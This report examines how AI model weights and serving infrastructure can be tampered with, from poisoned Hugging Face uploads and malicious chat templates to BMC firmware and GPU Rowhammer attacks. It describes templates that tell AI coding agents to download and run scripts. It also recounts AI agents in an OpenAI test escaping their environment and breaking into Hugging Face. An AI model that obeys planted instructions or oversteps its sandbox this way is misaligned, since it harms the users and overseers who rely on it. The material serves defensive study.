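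Oliveira and Fiser tried the attack on their own mock-up. They downloaded an image from an open registry, extracted the ONNX model, changed some of its parameters, repackaged the image and uploaded it again. They report no measurements of the model before and after the change. The demonstration therefore supports the claim that an attacker could deliver altered weights this way, but it gives little evidence of what those weights could achieve. The scenario that opens their article, in which a city's drivers receive large numbers of false traffic fines, is hypothetical.

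A real server could run the altered image if it requests the image by name, because it gets whatever image now has that name. An altered image will not match if the server instead requests it by digest, a fingerprint calculated from the original image's contents.

### Altered copies in public repositories

An attacker can also publish an altered model and wait for people to download it. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, has more than three million public model repositories. Many contain models whose weights someone has openly changed to suit a particular task or remove refusals, which the original licence often allows. The danger comes when someone passes off an altered copy as the original.

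The French company Mithril Security demonstrated this kind of attack in 2023 with PoisonGPT. Its researchers used ROME, the editing method described earlier, to make the open model GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under an account name one letter short of EleutherAI, the name of the real developer.

Criminals have since uploaded malicious models, but the known examples work differently. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a scan of every public model repository on Hugging Face by security researchers at malspark. In November 2026 they found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, all with altered chat templates. A chat template is a short script, stored with the model, that turns a conversation into the text the model reads.

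Two of the files also had Windows malware attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. Their templates contained instructions for the model to start each reply with a command, which would unpack and launch the malware if the user pasted it into a terminal. The templates in the other three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script. The malicious parts were separate from the weights, so malspark's cleaning tool can remove them without changing the weights.

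People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November. The number of victims cannot be higher than that and is probably much lower, because loading the files does no harm by itself and the two models with malware attached had ordinary templates until 26 November.

### The NemoClaw flaw

An attacker can also alter a template on someone else's machine. In August 2026, *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw (CVE-2026-65105). NemoClaw is NVIDIA's tool for running the AI agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. OpenClaw can get its answers from Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware.

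Ollama does not require a password. It normally accepts connections only from its own machine and rejects web requests addressed to a host name it does not recognise. The sandbox could not reach Ollama under those settings, so NemoClaw configured Ollama to accept connections from any network, which also disabled the host-name check. If the user then visited a malicious web page, the page could send commands to Ollama through the browser. NemoClaw's installer still displayed a message that Ollama was running on "localhost", which could lead users to think that only their own machine could reach it.

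Itach and Luz changed the model's chat template so that it added their instruction to any system prompt it received (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). They had considered planting the instruction in the model's default system prompt, but this would have failed because OpenClaw replaces the default with its own. In the demonstration, they gave the agent the same request before and after a visit to the malicious page, and the second reply contained their marker. The change lasted through later conversations, and the model's name and size stayed the same.

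Itach and Luz call their demonstration "model poisoning", but it altered the template rather than the weights, so a comparison of the weights with the originals would have found no difference. Their access also included commands to overwrite or delete whole models, so an attacker could have substituted a model with different weights.

NVIDIA released a fix for the flaw, as eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reported. According to ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), the fix was for macOS and Linux, and Windows installations were still vulnerable when the researchers disclosed the flaw publicly. Updating the software blocks this method of attack but does not restore a template that someone has already changed.

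### Changed weights and hidden code

A model file can do harm by containing weights that make the model misbehave, or a program that runs on the computer that opens the file.

Hidden programs are mainly a problem with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which was long the usual choice for models made with the PyTorch software. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call other Python functions. Loading a malicious file can therefore run an attacker's commands before the model is used, even if the weights in the file are normal.

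Scanners look for known malicious patterns in pickle files, but attackers can evade them. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that in the nullifAI case, attackers compressed the files in a way that the scanner PickleScan did not handle. Companies that relied on PickleScan may have treated those files as clean.

Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, avoids the problem because loading a file runs no code from it. Each file consists of a header, which lists the name, shape and number format of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves.

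The "safe" in safetensors refers only to loading. Someone with write access can change any of the numbers in a safetensors file, and it will still load normally because the format has no signature to check. The format also doesn't protect against malicious code or templates in other files stored with the weights. Operators who switch from pickle to safetensors avoid programs hidden in the weights file, but they still need a separate check, such as a digital signature, to detect altered weights.

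The two dangers can be linked, because code running on a server may be able to change other models there. Palo Alto Networks came close to doing this with the other Vertex AI flaw. Its researchers changed the container image used by an ordinary model and imported the model again. When Vertex AI deployed it, their code ran and gave them remote access. The account they reached had read-only access, so they copied other models in the project, including adapters for customised language models. With write access, they could have changed those models.

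### Destroying weights for ransom

Encrypting a checkpoint also alters it, and makes it useless to its owner. Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* on 20 July 2026 that the intruder from his earlier report had returned to the same server with ransomware designed for AI systems. Sysdig named the ransomware ENCFORGE.

ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including PyTorch, ONNX, GGUF, pickle and safetensors models, as well as training data. Safetensors files are designed to load safely, but this does not protect them from encryption. The program first shuts down any software that has the files open, which could include a program serving the model. It then encrypts parts of each file, which is faster than encrypting all of it, and the owner needs the attacker's key to decrypt them.

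The intruder got in through an old flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Its first attempt to download the ransomware failed. It wrote and revised six scripts over the next five and a half minutes, until it had a way to run the ransomware on the host.

Much less is known about the damage. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Sysdig described a single session and did not name the organisation or publish the number of encrypted files. The intruder started a real encryption run but may not have locked any models. There may not even have been a victim. In the first report, Clark mentions a file saved "inside the jail" and text planted for the intruder to read, which suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy for studying attackers, although Sysdig does not say so.

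Sysdig, which sells protection against such attacks, estimates that rebuilding a customised model costs between $75,000 and $500,000. Clark bases the estimate on cloud GPU prices for several training runs plus engineers' time, but gives no breakdown and no example of a company that paid this much.

He also writes that encrypted models cannot be restored, but they could be restored from the offline copies he recommends keeping. A company with a recent backup only has to copy the files back, and one that uses a published model unchanged can download it again. The estimate applies best to a company that has customised a model and has no other copy. If the training data was on the same machine, the company would have to reconstruct it first, which could raise the cost.

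### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Someone with enough access to Hugging Face's systems could alter models that many organisations download. In July 2026, AI agents broke into those systems during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. The agents had escaped the test environment and were looking for material that would help them with the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used exposed credentials with write access to the site and reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

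Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (applications that users host on the site) in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. It also checked its own container images and software packages and found them clean.

Later findings fit that account. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes that the company found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped. The agents did reach five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database. Dubach warns that the agents could still have had write access without using it to change the software.

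As far as Hugging Face could tell, the break-in altered no public models. The company's statement does not cover private models, which customers also keep on the site. The agents had little reason to change either kind, because they were looking for help with a test.

### Confirmed cases and demonstrations

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an attacker changing the weights of someone else's model to alter its behaviour. Three of the demonstrations changed weights in stored files, and two of those measured or showed the effect.

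| Event | Type | What changed | Were weights altered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky model, by Embrace The Red | Demonstration | The model file in use | Yes, with a measured effect |
| PoisonGPT, by Mithril Security | Demonstration | A copy of a published language model | Yes, with a visible effect |
| Registry attack, by Oliveira and Fiser | Demonstration | An ONNX model in a container image | Yes, with no reported effect |
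| Vertex AI, by Palo Alto Networks | Demonstration | The container image that a model used | No |
| NemoClaw, by Itach and Luz | Demonstration | A chat template | No |
| GGUF uploads, covered by ThreatRoundup | Real attack | Chat templates, with malware added to two files | None reported |
| ENCFORGE, reported by Clark | Real attack, possibly on a decoy | Unknown | Unknown |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Real intrusion by AI agents under test | No public models, as far as the company could tell | No evidence of it |

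The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has altered the weights in a model file. Ransomware leaves a note, and a scanner can find a suspicious command in a template. But a file with carefully edited weights still loads normally and can pass general tests, so the victim may not know there is anything to report.

Whoever uploaded the malicious GGUF models could have edited the weights, but put the attack in the template, where a few lines of text were enough. Editing the weights would have taken more work and been no better at stealing passwords. Weight editing makes more sense for an attacker who wants one particular model to give wrong answers for months without anyone noticing.

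## Altering a running model from the server that hosts it

A replica can give altered answers even when its checkpoint file exactly matches the developer's release. Operators check the file before or while the server loads it, but the model then runs from a copy in memory, which the check does not cover.

Security researchers call this weakness "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU), and it is much older than large language models. *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing*, a paper from Dartmouth College, describes it in ordinary software. A trusted-computing system takes a fingerprint of a program just before loading it into memory, then treats it as unchanged. If someone changes the program afterwards, the security chip still holds the original fingerprint.

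The security company Eclypsium applied this idea to AI in its report *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, published on 29 October 2026. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes a passage that calls the problem an "integrity gap" between the file the server loaded and the running state that produces the answers. Adapters and system prompts are also in memory, so an attacker could alter them in the same way.

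### Which parts of a server can reach the weights

*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls which memory each program can use. An attacker who takes control of the kernel, through administrator rights or a kernel flaw, can change the weights in main memory on their way to the GPU, or use the GPU driver to change them once they are there. On a host that several tenants share, an attacker who controls the hypervisor normally has the same power over every virtual machine.

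The serving software has to write the weights into memory to load them, so an attacker who takes over that software can usually change them without controlling the kernel.

Network cards and disk controllers, like GPUs, can read and write main memory directly, which is called direct memory access. Some servers also let network cards write straight into GPU memory to speed up loading. An attacker who has replaced the firmware of one of these devices could use this access to overwrite weights. To replace the firmware, the attacker needs administrator rights, a flaw in the update process or a chance to tamper with the part before delivery. Eclypsium warns that some components reach AI data centres already tampered with or counterfeit.

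The usual defence is the IOMMU, a circuit that limits each device to the memory the operating system has assigned to it. To make a precise edit, an attacker also has to know where the serving software put each block of weights, because a malicious device works with memory addresses, not named layers.

The boot firmware, often still called the BIOS, runs before the host's operating system. An attacker who alters it can change the kernel as it loads or switch off protections such as the IOMMU. Many servers accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the attacker must get around that check.

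Weights that an attacker changes in GPU memory disappear when the model reloads from a correct file. The attacker's access can last much longer and lets them make the change again:

| What the attacker changed | After the model reloads | After the host restarts | After someone reinstalls the operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in GPU memory | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A copy of the weight file in main memory | May still be there | Gone | Gone |
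| The kernel, in memory only | Still there | Gone | Gone |
| The kernel or GPU driver on disk | Still there | Still there, unless a startup check rejects it | Gone |
| Boot, device or BMC firmware | Still there | Still there | Still there |

The second row reflects how operating systems keep recently read files in spare main memory. A model that reloads on the same host may get its weights from there instead of from the disk, so an operator who restarts only the serving software could load the altered weights again.

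### Attacks through the management controller

The BMC is a small computer that manages the server. *DEFCON34 LightsOut*, the slides for a talk at the DEF CON hacking conference, says the BMC can switch the power on and off, take over the keyboard and screen, present the host with a virtual USB drive to start from, and update the boot firmware. An attacker who controls the BMC can use these normal functions to restart the host with altered system software. The host then loads the correct weights, and the altered software changes them.

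The restart interrupts the service, which might lead an operator to investigate. Some BMCs can access the host's main memory directly, and an attacker who controls one may not need a restart.

CVE-2024-54085 shows how an outsider could get this far. It is a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC firmware, which many server manufacturers use, and it lets an attacker bypass the login remotely. Eclypsium found it and disclosed it in March 2025. It received 10.0, the highest possible score, on the standard severity scale. It later became the first BMC flaw in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The listing is evidence that someone used the flaw, but not that anyone used it to alter an AI model.

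The attacker still has to connect to the BMC. Operators are supposed to keep BMCs on a separate management network, away from the internet, which would stop most outsiders but not an intruder already on that network. The flaw could also be exploited from the host itself, so a customer with full control of a rented server might have been able to use it.

AMI has fixed CVE-2024-54085, but BMC firmware has had many other flaws. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits. NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of machines.

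Attackers have already hidden malware in a BMC. The DEF CON slides list iLOBleed, an implant that the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found in 2021 in iLO 4, the management controller of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. It blocked firmware updates but made them appear to succeed, so an administrator who updated to remove it would have thought it was gone. It was designed to wipe disks and had nothing to do with AI.

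### When a rented server passes to the next customer

Firmware that survives a reinstallation is a particular problem for bare-metal servers, which a cloud company rents out whole, giving the customer full control of the machine. When the rental ends, the company wipes the disks and rents the server to someone else.

In 2019 Eclypsium tested whether a firmware change would survive a cloud provider's cleaning of a server between customers, in research it named Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM, flipped one harmless bit in the firmware of the baseboard management controller (BMC) and added a user account to the BMC. They then returned the server and rented the same machine again. IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but not the altered firmware.

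A malicious customer could have left a backdoor in the same way. If the next customer ran an AI model on the server, the attacker might have been able to reach the model's weights without breaking into that customer's account. Cloudborne did not test this step. An attacker also has little control over who rents the server next, so the method is better suited to untargeted attacks than to attacks on a specific customer.

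IBM responded by reinstalling the BMC firmware on every server before reassigning it. That should remove an ordinary backdoor, provided the reinstallation doesn't depend on firmware that the attacker controls. It is unclear how many other companies do the same. Eclypsium still lists checking firmware between jobs on shared machines as a challenge for AI data centres.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

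Eclypsium's October 2026 report included a demonstration on an NVIDIA platform, with NVIDIA taking part as a partner. Garland (2026) writes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Eclypsium's announcement, that the work was meant to show how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. Eclypsium gave the research to CNN first, and Lyngaas (2026) reported it the same day in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

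The Taiwanese news site yam News carried the details in an article by 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. The researchers altered models' weights remotely in two scenarios:

- A model that estimated the chance of China invading Taiwan gave a higher probability after the change.
- A model that advised a patient with chest pain told the patient to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care.

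According to Eclypsium, altering a running model from its host server takes less than a minute, and the model's users notice nothing. That time presumably covers only the change to the weights. The attacker must first break into the server, which could take far longer.

The altered forecast is harder to detect than the altered medical advice. Nobody knows the true probability of an invasion, so an analyst who saw a somewhat higher number would have no correct answer to compare it with. A doctor would recognise the medical advice as dangerous, but a patient might not. An operator's routine tests would catch the altered advice only if they included a similar question.

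何's article does not name the models, the layer that the researchers took over, or the size of the change in the forecast. It also does not report how well the altered models answered unrelated questions. This matters because, as in the bit-flip experiments, an edit can damage a model's other abilities, and a general test would then expose it. The demonstration is good evidence that someone who controls the infrastructure can change a running model's answers to users, but the article's account of it is much weaker evidence about how often such an attack would succeed unnoticed.

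Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a platform that checks GPUs, servers and BMCs for tampering and known flaws. It also had an earlier tie to its partner, NVIDIA. Eclypsium (2025) announced in December 2025 that it had joined NVIDIA Inception, a programme for start-ups. However, 何 reports that two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings and that Eclypsium briefed CISA and the National Security Agency. NVIDIA also had a reason not to exaggerate the weaknesses of its own platform, though Eclypsium stresses that the attack would work on other companies' hardware too.

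### What NVIDIA's reply assumes

According to 何, an NVIDIA spokesperson responded that the industry already knew about these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block such attacks. Whether the protections block an attack depends on which ones the server has, whether they are on, and what the attacker controls.

The IOMMU is the obvious protection against a malicious device, but operators do not always enable it. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes an account of two research teams that took over a host by flipping bits in its GPU's memory. The attack worked only with the IOMMU disabled, "as is the default in BIOS settings". The operator of such a server would have to enable the IOMMU before NVIDIA's reply applied.

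The kernel sets the IOMMU's rules for which memory each device can use, so the IOMMU does little against an attacker who controls the kernel. That attacker can change the rules or write to the memory from the central processor. An attacker who controls the BMC may also be able to bypass the IOMMU by installing boot firmware that leaves it off.

Protecting a running model from the host's kernel requires confidential computing, which isolates a program's memory from the rest of the host. VentureBeat reports that 18% of organisations surveyed by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research firm IDC had it in production, and another 57% were running pilots. The survey covered confidential computing in general, so the share using it to protect models on GPUs was probably smaller. 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestation, the signed evidence that the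 protection is in place.

Confidential computing also depends on the software inside the protected area being secure. An attacker who takes over the serving software there has permission to write to the weights.

NVIDIA's reply is convincing when the server is carefully configured and the attacker controls only a device, but not when the server uses default settings or the attacker controls the kernel of an ordinary host. Geller identifies the host as the easiest target.

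### Why not change the answers directly?

An attacker who controls the host could rewrite the model's answers on their way to the user without changing the weights. Eclypsium has warned that a backdoor in the BMC firmware of NVIDIA's DGX servers could let an attacker control the models, their training data and "the results of using the models". Rewriting an answer gives the attacker exactly the words they want, without having to search for sensitive bits, calculate an edit with a method such as ROME or risk damaging the model.

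Adding a hidden instruction to the system prompt is also simpler than editing weights. Itach and Luz did something similar by changing a chat template. An attacker with this much access could also steal customers' prompts and passwords, which most criminals would probably find more useful than a biased model.

So the objection is right for many attacks. An attacker who can keep control of the host and wants to change a few predictable answers does not need to edit the weights. Editing them offers an advantage in four situations.

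An attacker who alters a running model's weights can then delete their tools and disconnect, and the model will keep giving altered answers until it reloads. A program that rewrites the model's answers would have to keep running on the host, where security software or an administrator might find it. However, a hidden program could survive the reload, while the altered weights would not.

**The attacker can't predict the questions.** Patients can describe chest pain in many ways and languages, then ask follow-up questions. A program that rewrites answers would have to recognise all of these and keep the conversation consistent. A well-chosen change to the weights could affect the answers to all of them at once.

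The same applies to models that write code. Eclypsium's report, which Geller quotes, suggests that a subtle change could push a model towards "weakening certificate validation" (the check that a program is connected to the right server) or towards using unsafe outside software. An attacker's program that rewrote the model's answers instead would have to analyse each piece of code and add a flaw without breaking the code. A hidden instruction in the system prompt could have broadly the same effect with much less effort, but the model might reveal it to a user or mention it in its written reasoning.

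The objection assumes that the attacker can run programs on the host, but some attackers have only partial control. Someone who can only flip bits in memory cannot rewrite answers, and a malicious device may be able to write to memory but not follow what the serving software is doing. For these attackers, altering stored numbers may be the only option.

Altered weights in a running model pass to any replica that loads its weights from that model. If engineers continue training the altered model and save the result, the new checkpoint includes the change, which can then survive every later restart. A program that rewrites a model's answers on one host would not spread in these ways.

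Full control of the host also removes one of the main obstacles to precise weight edits, which is that the attacker must know the weights. On an ordinary host, an attacker who controls the kernel can copy the weights from memory, then work out and test the edit on another machine before changing the running model.

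## Flipping bits in GPU memory with Rowhammer

An attacker can use Rowhammer to alter a running model's weights without any control of the host. They only have to run an ordinary program on the same GPU as the model or, in some versions, on the same server. The program repeatedly reads its own memory, and the electrical side effects change bits in memory that belongs to someone else.

### How repeated access disturbs neighbouring rows

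A server's main memory and a GPU's memory are both DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every cell many times a second. The RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation GPU, refreshes each cell about every 23 milliseconds.

The cells sit in rows, and the memory has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation makes the charge in nearby rows leak slightly faster. If a program activates a row often enough before the nearby rows are next refreshed, a weak cell in one of those rows can end up holding the wrong value.

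A Rowhammer program only accesses its own rows of memory, so it follows the rules that operating systems and GPU drivers use to keep programs apart. But one tenant's rows can be physically next to another's on the chip, and software rules can't stop charge from leaking.

Memory has become easier to disturb as manufacturers have packed the cells closer together. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, cite earlier measurements showing that flipping a bit takes about 139,000 activations in DDR3 (an older type of computer memory), 10,000 in its successor DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4 (a low-power type). Manufacturers responded with an on-chip defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers use decoy rows to evade it.

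Researchers first reported Rowhammer publicly in 2014, in computers with DDR3 memory. The next year, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien used it to take control of an operating system's kernel. Neural networks became a target in 2019, when Terminal Brain Damage simulated the effect of flipping single bits in their weights. DeepHammer (2020), by Fan Yao, Adnan Siraj Rakin and Deliang Fan, caused real bit flips in a computer's main memory and chained them to ruin a network's accuracy.

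All of this work targeted CPU memory. GPUs looked harder to attack because their memory responds more slowly, which limits how many times a row can be activated between refreshes, and because NVIDIA keeps secret how addresses map to rows.

### GPUHammer

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first known Rowhammer flips in the memory of a discrete NVIDIA GPU. The researchers tested an RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 graphics memory. They hammered four banks (sections of a memory chip) for about 30 hours each and found eight flips in total. An A6000 has 384 banks, according to Hu and colleagues, so the test covered about 1% of them.

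Eight bit flips were enough to wreck a model. The researchers ran five well-known image classifiers one at a time, using FP16 weights. The classifiers sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories. For each model, the researchers made 50 attempts in about 30 minutes, moving the model in memory each time so that the same weak cell held part of a different weight. They reported the most damaging attempt for each model.

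| Model | Accuracy before | Lowest accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%, so the models had become useless. The attack also needed far fewer than 50 attempts. After eight attempts with one of the damaging flips, the models had lost an average of more than 99% of their accuracy.

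The researchers tried four of the eight flips on the models. Two of them hit the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight, which can make the weight enormous, and these caused all the damage shown in the table. The other two hit mantissa bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Shifting the model in memory changed which weight a flip hit, but the flip still hit the same bit position within the weight.

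The same attack failed on models with FP32 weights because none of the flips lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight. The FP32 format gave no protection, since flipping that bit is at least as harmful there. Lin and colleagues expected to find a suitable flip if they searched more of the card.

The attack requires the attacker and the victim to share a GPU, with their data in the same memory bank and error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. The experiment also relied on a memory manager that immediately reuses any memory a program releases, so the attacker could release memory containing a known weak cell and expect the victim's model to be stored there.

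GPUHammer is good evidence that one tenant can break another's model, but not that a tenant can tamper with it subtly. The researchers did not choose which weight to alter, and an operator would soon notice a classifier that gets almost everything wrong.

### From damaged weights to control of the host

Three papers in April 2026 described a more powerful attack, which flips bits in the GPU's page tables rather than in the model's weights. These tables record where each program's data sits in physical memory. The GPU uses them on every memory access and stores them in its own memory, where Rowhammer can reach them.

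A flipped bit in a page table can direct the attacker's program to memory belonging to another program or to the GPU driver. If the program can then edit the page tables, it can read and write all of the GPU's memory. An attacker with this access can edit a model's weights as precisely as one who controls the host.

Hu and colleagues, who developed GDDRHammer, also used the GPU to access the host's main memory. This took an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials, not counting the search for a suitable flip, which the attacker must do first. On 16 vulnerable A6000 cards, they found an average of 4.65 flips per hour, and 9.2% of flips were usable in their experiments. At those rates, an attacker would need a little over two hours to find a usable flip.

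In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues gained the same kind of access and used it to get root privileges (full administrator rights) on the host. They attacked the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, as well as the A6000. Tom's Hardware reports 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on the A6000.

The third attack, GPUBreach, came from the University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer. It also corrupted the GPU's page tables but reached the host differently (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *GPUBreach*). According to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*, the researchers exploited newly discovered memory-safety bugs in NVIDIA's driver to gain root privileges.

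### What the IOMMU blocks

GPUBreach took that route because of the IOMMU. When a GPU tries to read or write main memory, the IOMMU looks up the address in a table that the operating system controls. If the operating system hasn't given the GPU access to that memory, the IOMMU blocks the request.

GDDRHammer and GeForge, the two attacks Schneier describes, make the GPU access the host's memory, so both need the IOMMU to be off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a disabled IOMMU as common on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

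GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU only checks requests from devices, and GPUBreach causes the driver, which runs on the central processor, to corrupt the host's memory. NVIDIA can fix the driver bugs, which would close this route until someone finds new ones, but a driver fix would not stop Rowhammer from flipping bits in GPU memory.

The IOMMU does little to protect the weights, because it guards the host's main memory and a model in service runs from GPU memory. Turning it on can stop GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching the host, but the attacker could still rewrite a model on the same GPU.

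### How ECC corrects one flip and can miss three

Error-correcting code (ECC) is the defence most relevant to the weights. The memory stores a few check bits with each block of data and uses them to look for errors whenever it reads the block. The usual design corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two.

A small version with eight bits shows how this works. Suppose the memory has to store the data 1011. It puts them in bits 3, 5, 6 and 7, then sets bits 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

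- Group A, worth 1, contains bits 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group B, worth 2, contains bits 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group C, worth 4, contains bits 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The first seven bits are then 0110011. The eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even, so here it is 0. When the memory reads the block, it counts again and adds up the values of any groups that have become odd:

| Flipped bits | Groups that are now odd | Total number of 1s | Response of the memory |
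|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | B and C (2 + 4 = 6) | Odd | Flips bit 6 back, which restores the data |
| 3 and 6 | A and C (1 + 4 = 5) | Even | Reports an error that it cannot correct |
| 3, 6 and 7 | B (2) | Odd | Flips bit 2, which was correct, and reports a successful correction |

If one bit flips, the sum gives its position. If two flip, the sum gives the position of a bit that didn't flip, but the even total shows that there is more than one error. Three flips make the total odd again, so the memory mistakes them for a single error elsewhere, "corrects" a fourth bit and passes on the bad data without warning.

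NVIDIA does not publish the design of its ECC, but Lin and colleagues concluded from the errors they caused that the A6000 has one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which can hold eight FP16 weights. ECC would therefore have stopped GPUHammer, which produced only single flips. To get past ECC, an attacker has to cause several flips within the same 16 bytes, and the early GPU attacks produced far too few flips for that to be likely.

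ECC also doesn't detect changes made through normal writes, because the memory calculates new check bits to match the new data. An attacker who has gained write access through a corrupted page table can therefore overwrite weights without causing any ECC errors.

### How GPUThor defeated ECC

The Toronto group published GPUThor on 25 August 2026 and presented it at the CCS security conference in November. The attack produces enough flips to defeat ECC. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 114,488 flips per gigabyte on an A6000. They report 16 for GPUHammer and 758 for GDDRHammer. GPUThor improves on those attacks mainly by aiming many more of its accesses at the rows next to the target and fewer at decoys.

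This made taking over the host very fast on cards without ECC. On the A6000, the whole process, including the search for a usable flip, took 1.1 minutes, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's hammering method.

The researchers then turned ECC on and hammered four banks of the A6000 for about a day each. They got 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it wrongly treated as corrected.

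Each of the 94 errors, about one per hour, stopped every program on the GPU and made the card unusable until a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that the attack would make a cloud server unavailable 22.7% of the time if recovery takes about 20 minutes, as an earlier study found. The card also marks itself as faulty after nine such errors in one bank, which the attack caused in less than 18 hours. An operator might then return a healthy GPU to the manufacturer.

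Both kinds of error also gave the researchers control of the host:

- The triple flip caused no crash, so they could follow the same route as GPUBreach. This gave them root privileges with both ECC and the IOMMU on.
- After a double flip, the GPU carries on for about 10 milliseconds before the driver shuts it down. The researchers needed less than one millisecond to gain root privileges, but this worked only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable.

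The final step took less than two minutes, but the attacker first spent about four days searching the card for flips that could be combined. The attacker also had sole use of the GPU, which made its memory layout predictable. GPUThor therefore shows that ECC does not stop a patient attacker from taking over the host, although it does not demonstrate the attack on a GPU that other tenants are using at the same time.

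The result with both protections on is based on a single triple flip. The four banks tested were only about 1% of the card's memory, so the card probably has other triple flips, but one is too few to estimate how common they are or how many cards have any.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained root privileges using four models of card with ECC on. The GPUThor paper reports this only for the A6000. The researchers rented the other three, the A4000, A4500 and A5000, from a cloud company that did not let them turn ECC on. With ECC off, all three had double bit flips within the same 16 bytes, and the A5000 had two triple flips, so all three would probably be vulnerable with ECC on too.

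| Attack | What the attacker gains | Does it work with the IOMMU on? | Does it work with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, by Lin and colleagues | Damage to another tenant's model | Yes, because it stays in GPU memory | No |
| GDDRHammer, by Hu and colleagues | All GPU memory and the host's memory | Only within GPU memory | No |
| GeForge, by Wan and colleagues | All GPU memory and root privileges on the host | Only within GPU memory | No |
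| GPUBreach, by Lin and colleagues | All GPU memory and root privileges on the host | Yes | No |
| GPUThor, by Lin and colleagues | Crashes, or root privileges on the host | Yes with a triple flip, but a double flip gives root only with it off | Yes |

### Which GPUs researchers have tested

The successful attacks were all on workstation or desktop cards with GDDR6 memory. Some cloud providers rent out these cards, but large language models usually run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips on top of one another. Few tests of these data-centre GPUs have been published, and those were small.

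| GPU | Type | Memory | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | Workstation | GDDR6 | 17 cards, GDDRHammer | Flips on 16 |
| RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000 | Workstation | GDDR6 | One card of each, GPUThor | Flips on all three |
| RTX 3060 | Desktop | GDDR6 | GeForge | 1,171 flips |
| RTX 6000 Ada | Workstation | GDDR6X, according to Hu and colleagues | Eight cards, GDDRHammer | No flips |
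| A10, L4 and L40 | Data centre | GDDR6 | 1 GB of memory on each, GPUThor | No flips |
| A30 | Data centre | HBM2 | 1 GB of memory, GPUThor | No flips |
| A100 | Data centre | HBM2e | Four banks, GPUHammer | No flips |
| H100, H200 and B200 | Data centre | HBM3 or HBM3e | None in the GPUHammer, GDDRHammer or GPUThor papers | Unknown |

The 16 vulnerable A6000 cards ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte in the GDDRHammer tests, so a single card is a poor guide to its whole model line. Until Hu and colleagues tested 17 A6000 cards, GPUHammer's original result on one could have been a fluke.

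The results for HBM are reassuring, but they are weak evidence that it resists Rowhammer. GPUHammer was the least powerful of these attacks and the only one in the table tested on an A100. GPUThor is much stronger, but its designers tuned it to the defences in GDDR6 memory, and chips with other defences may need a different approach. The A10 had no flips even though it uses the same GPU chip design as the A6000, so the type of memory isn't the only factor.

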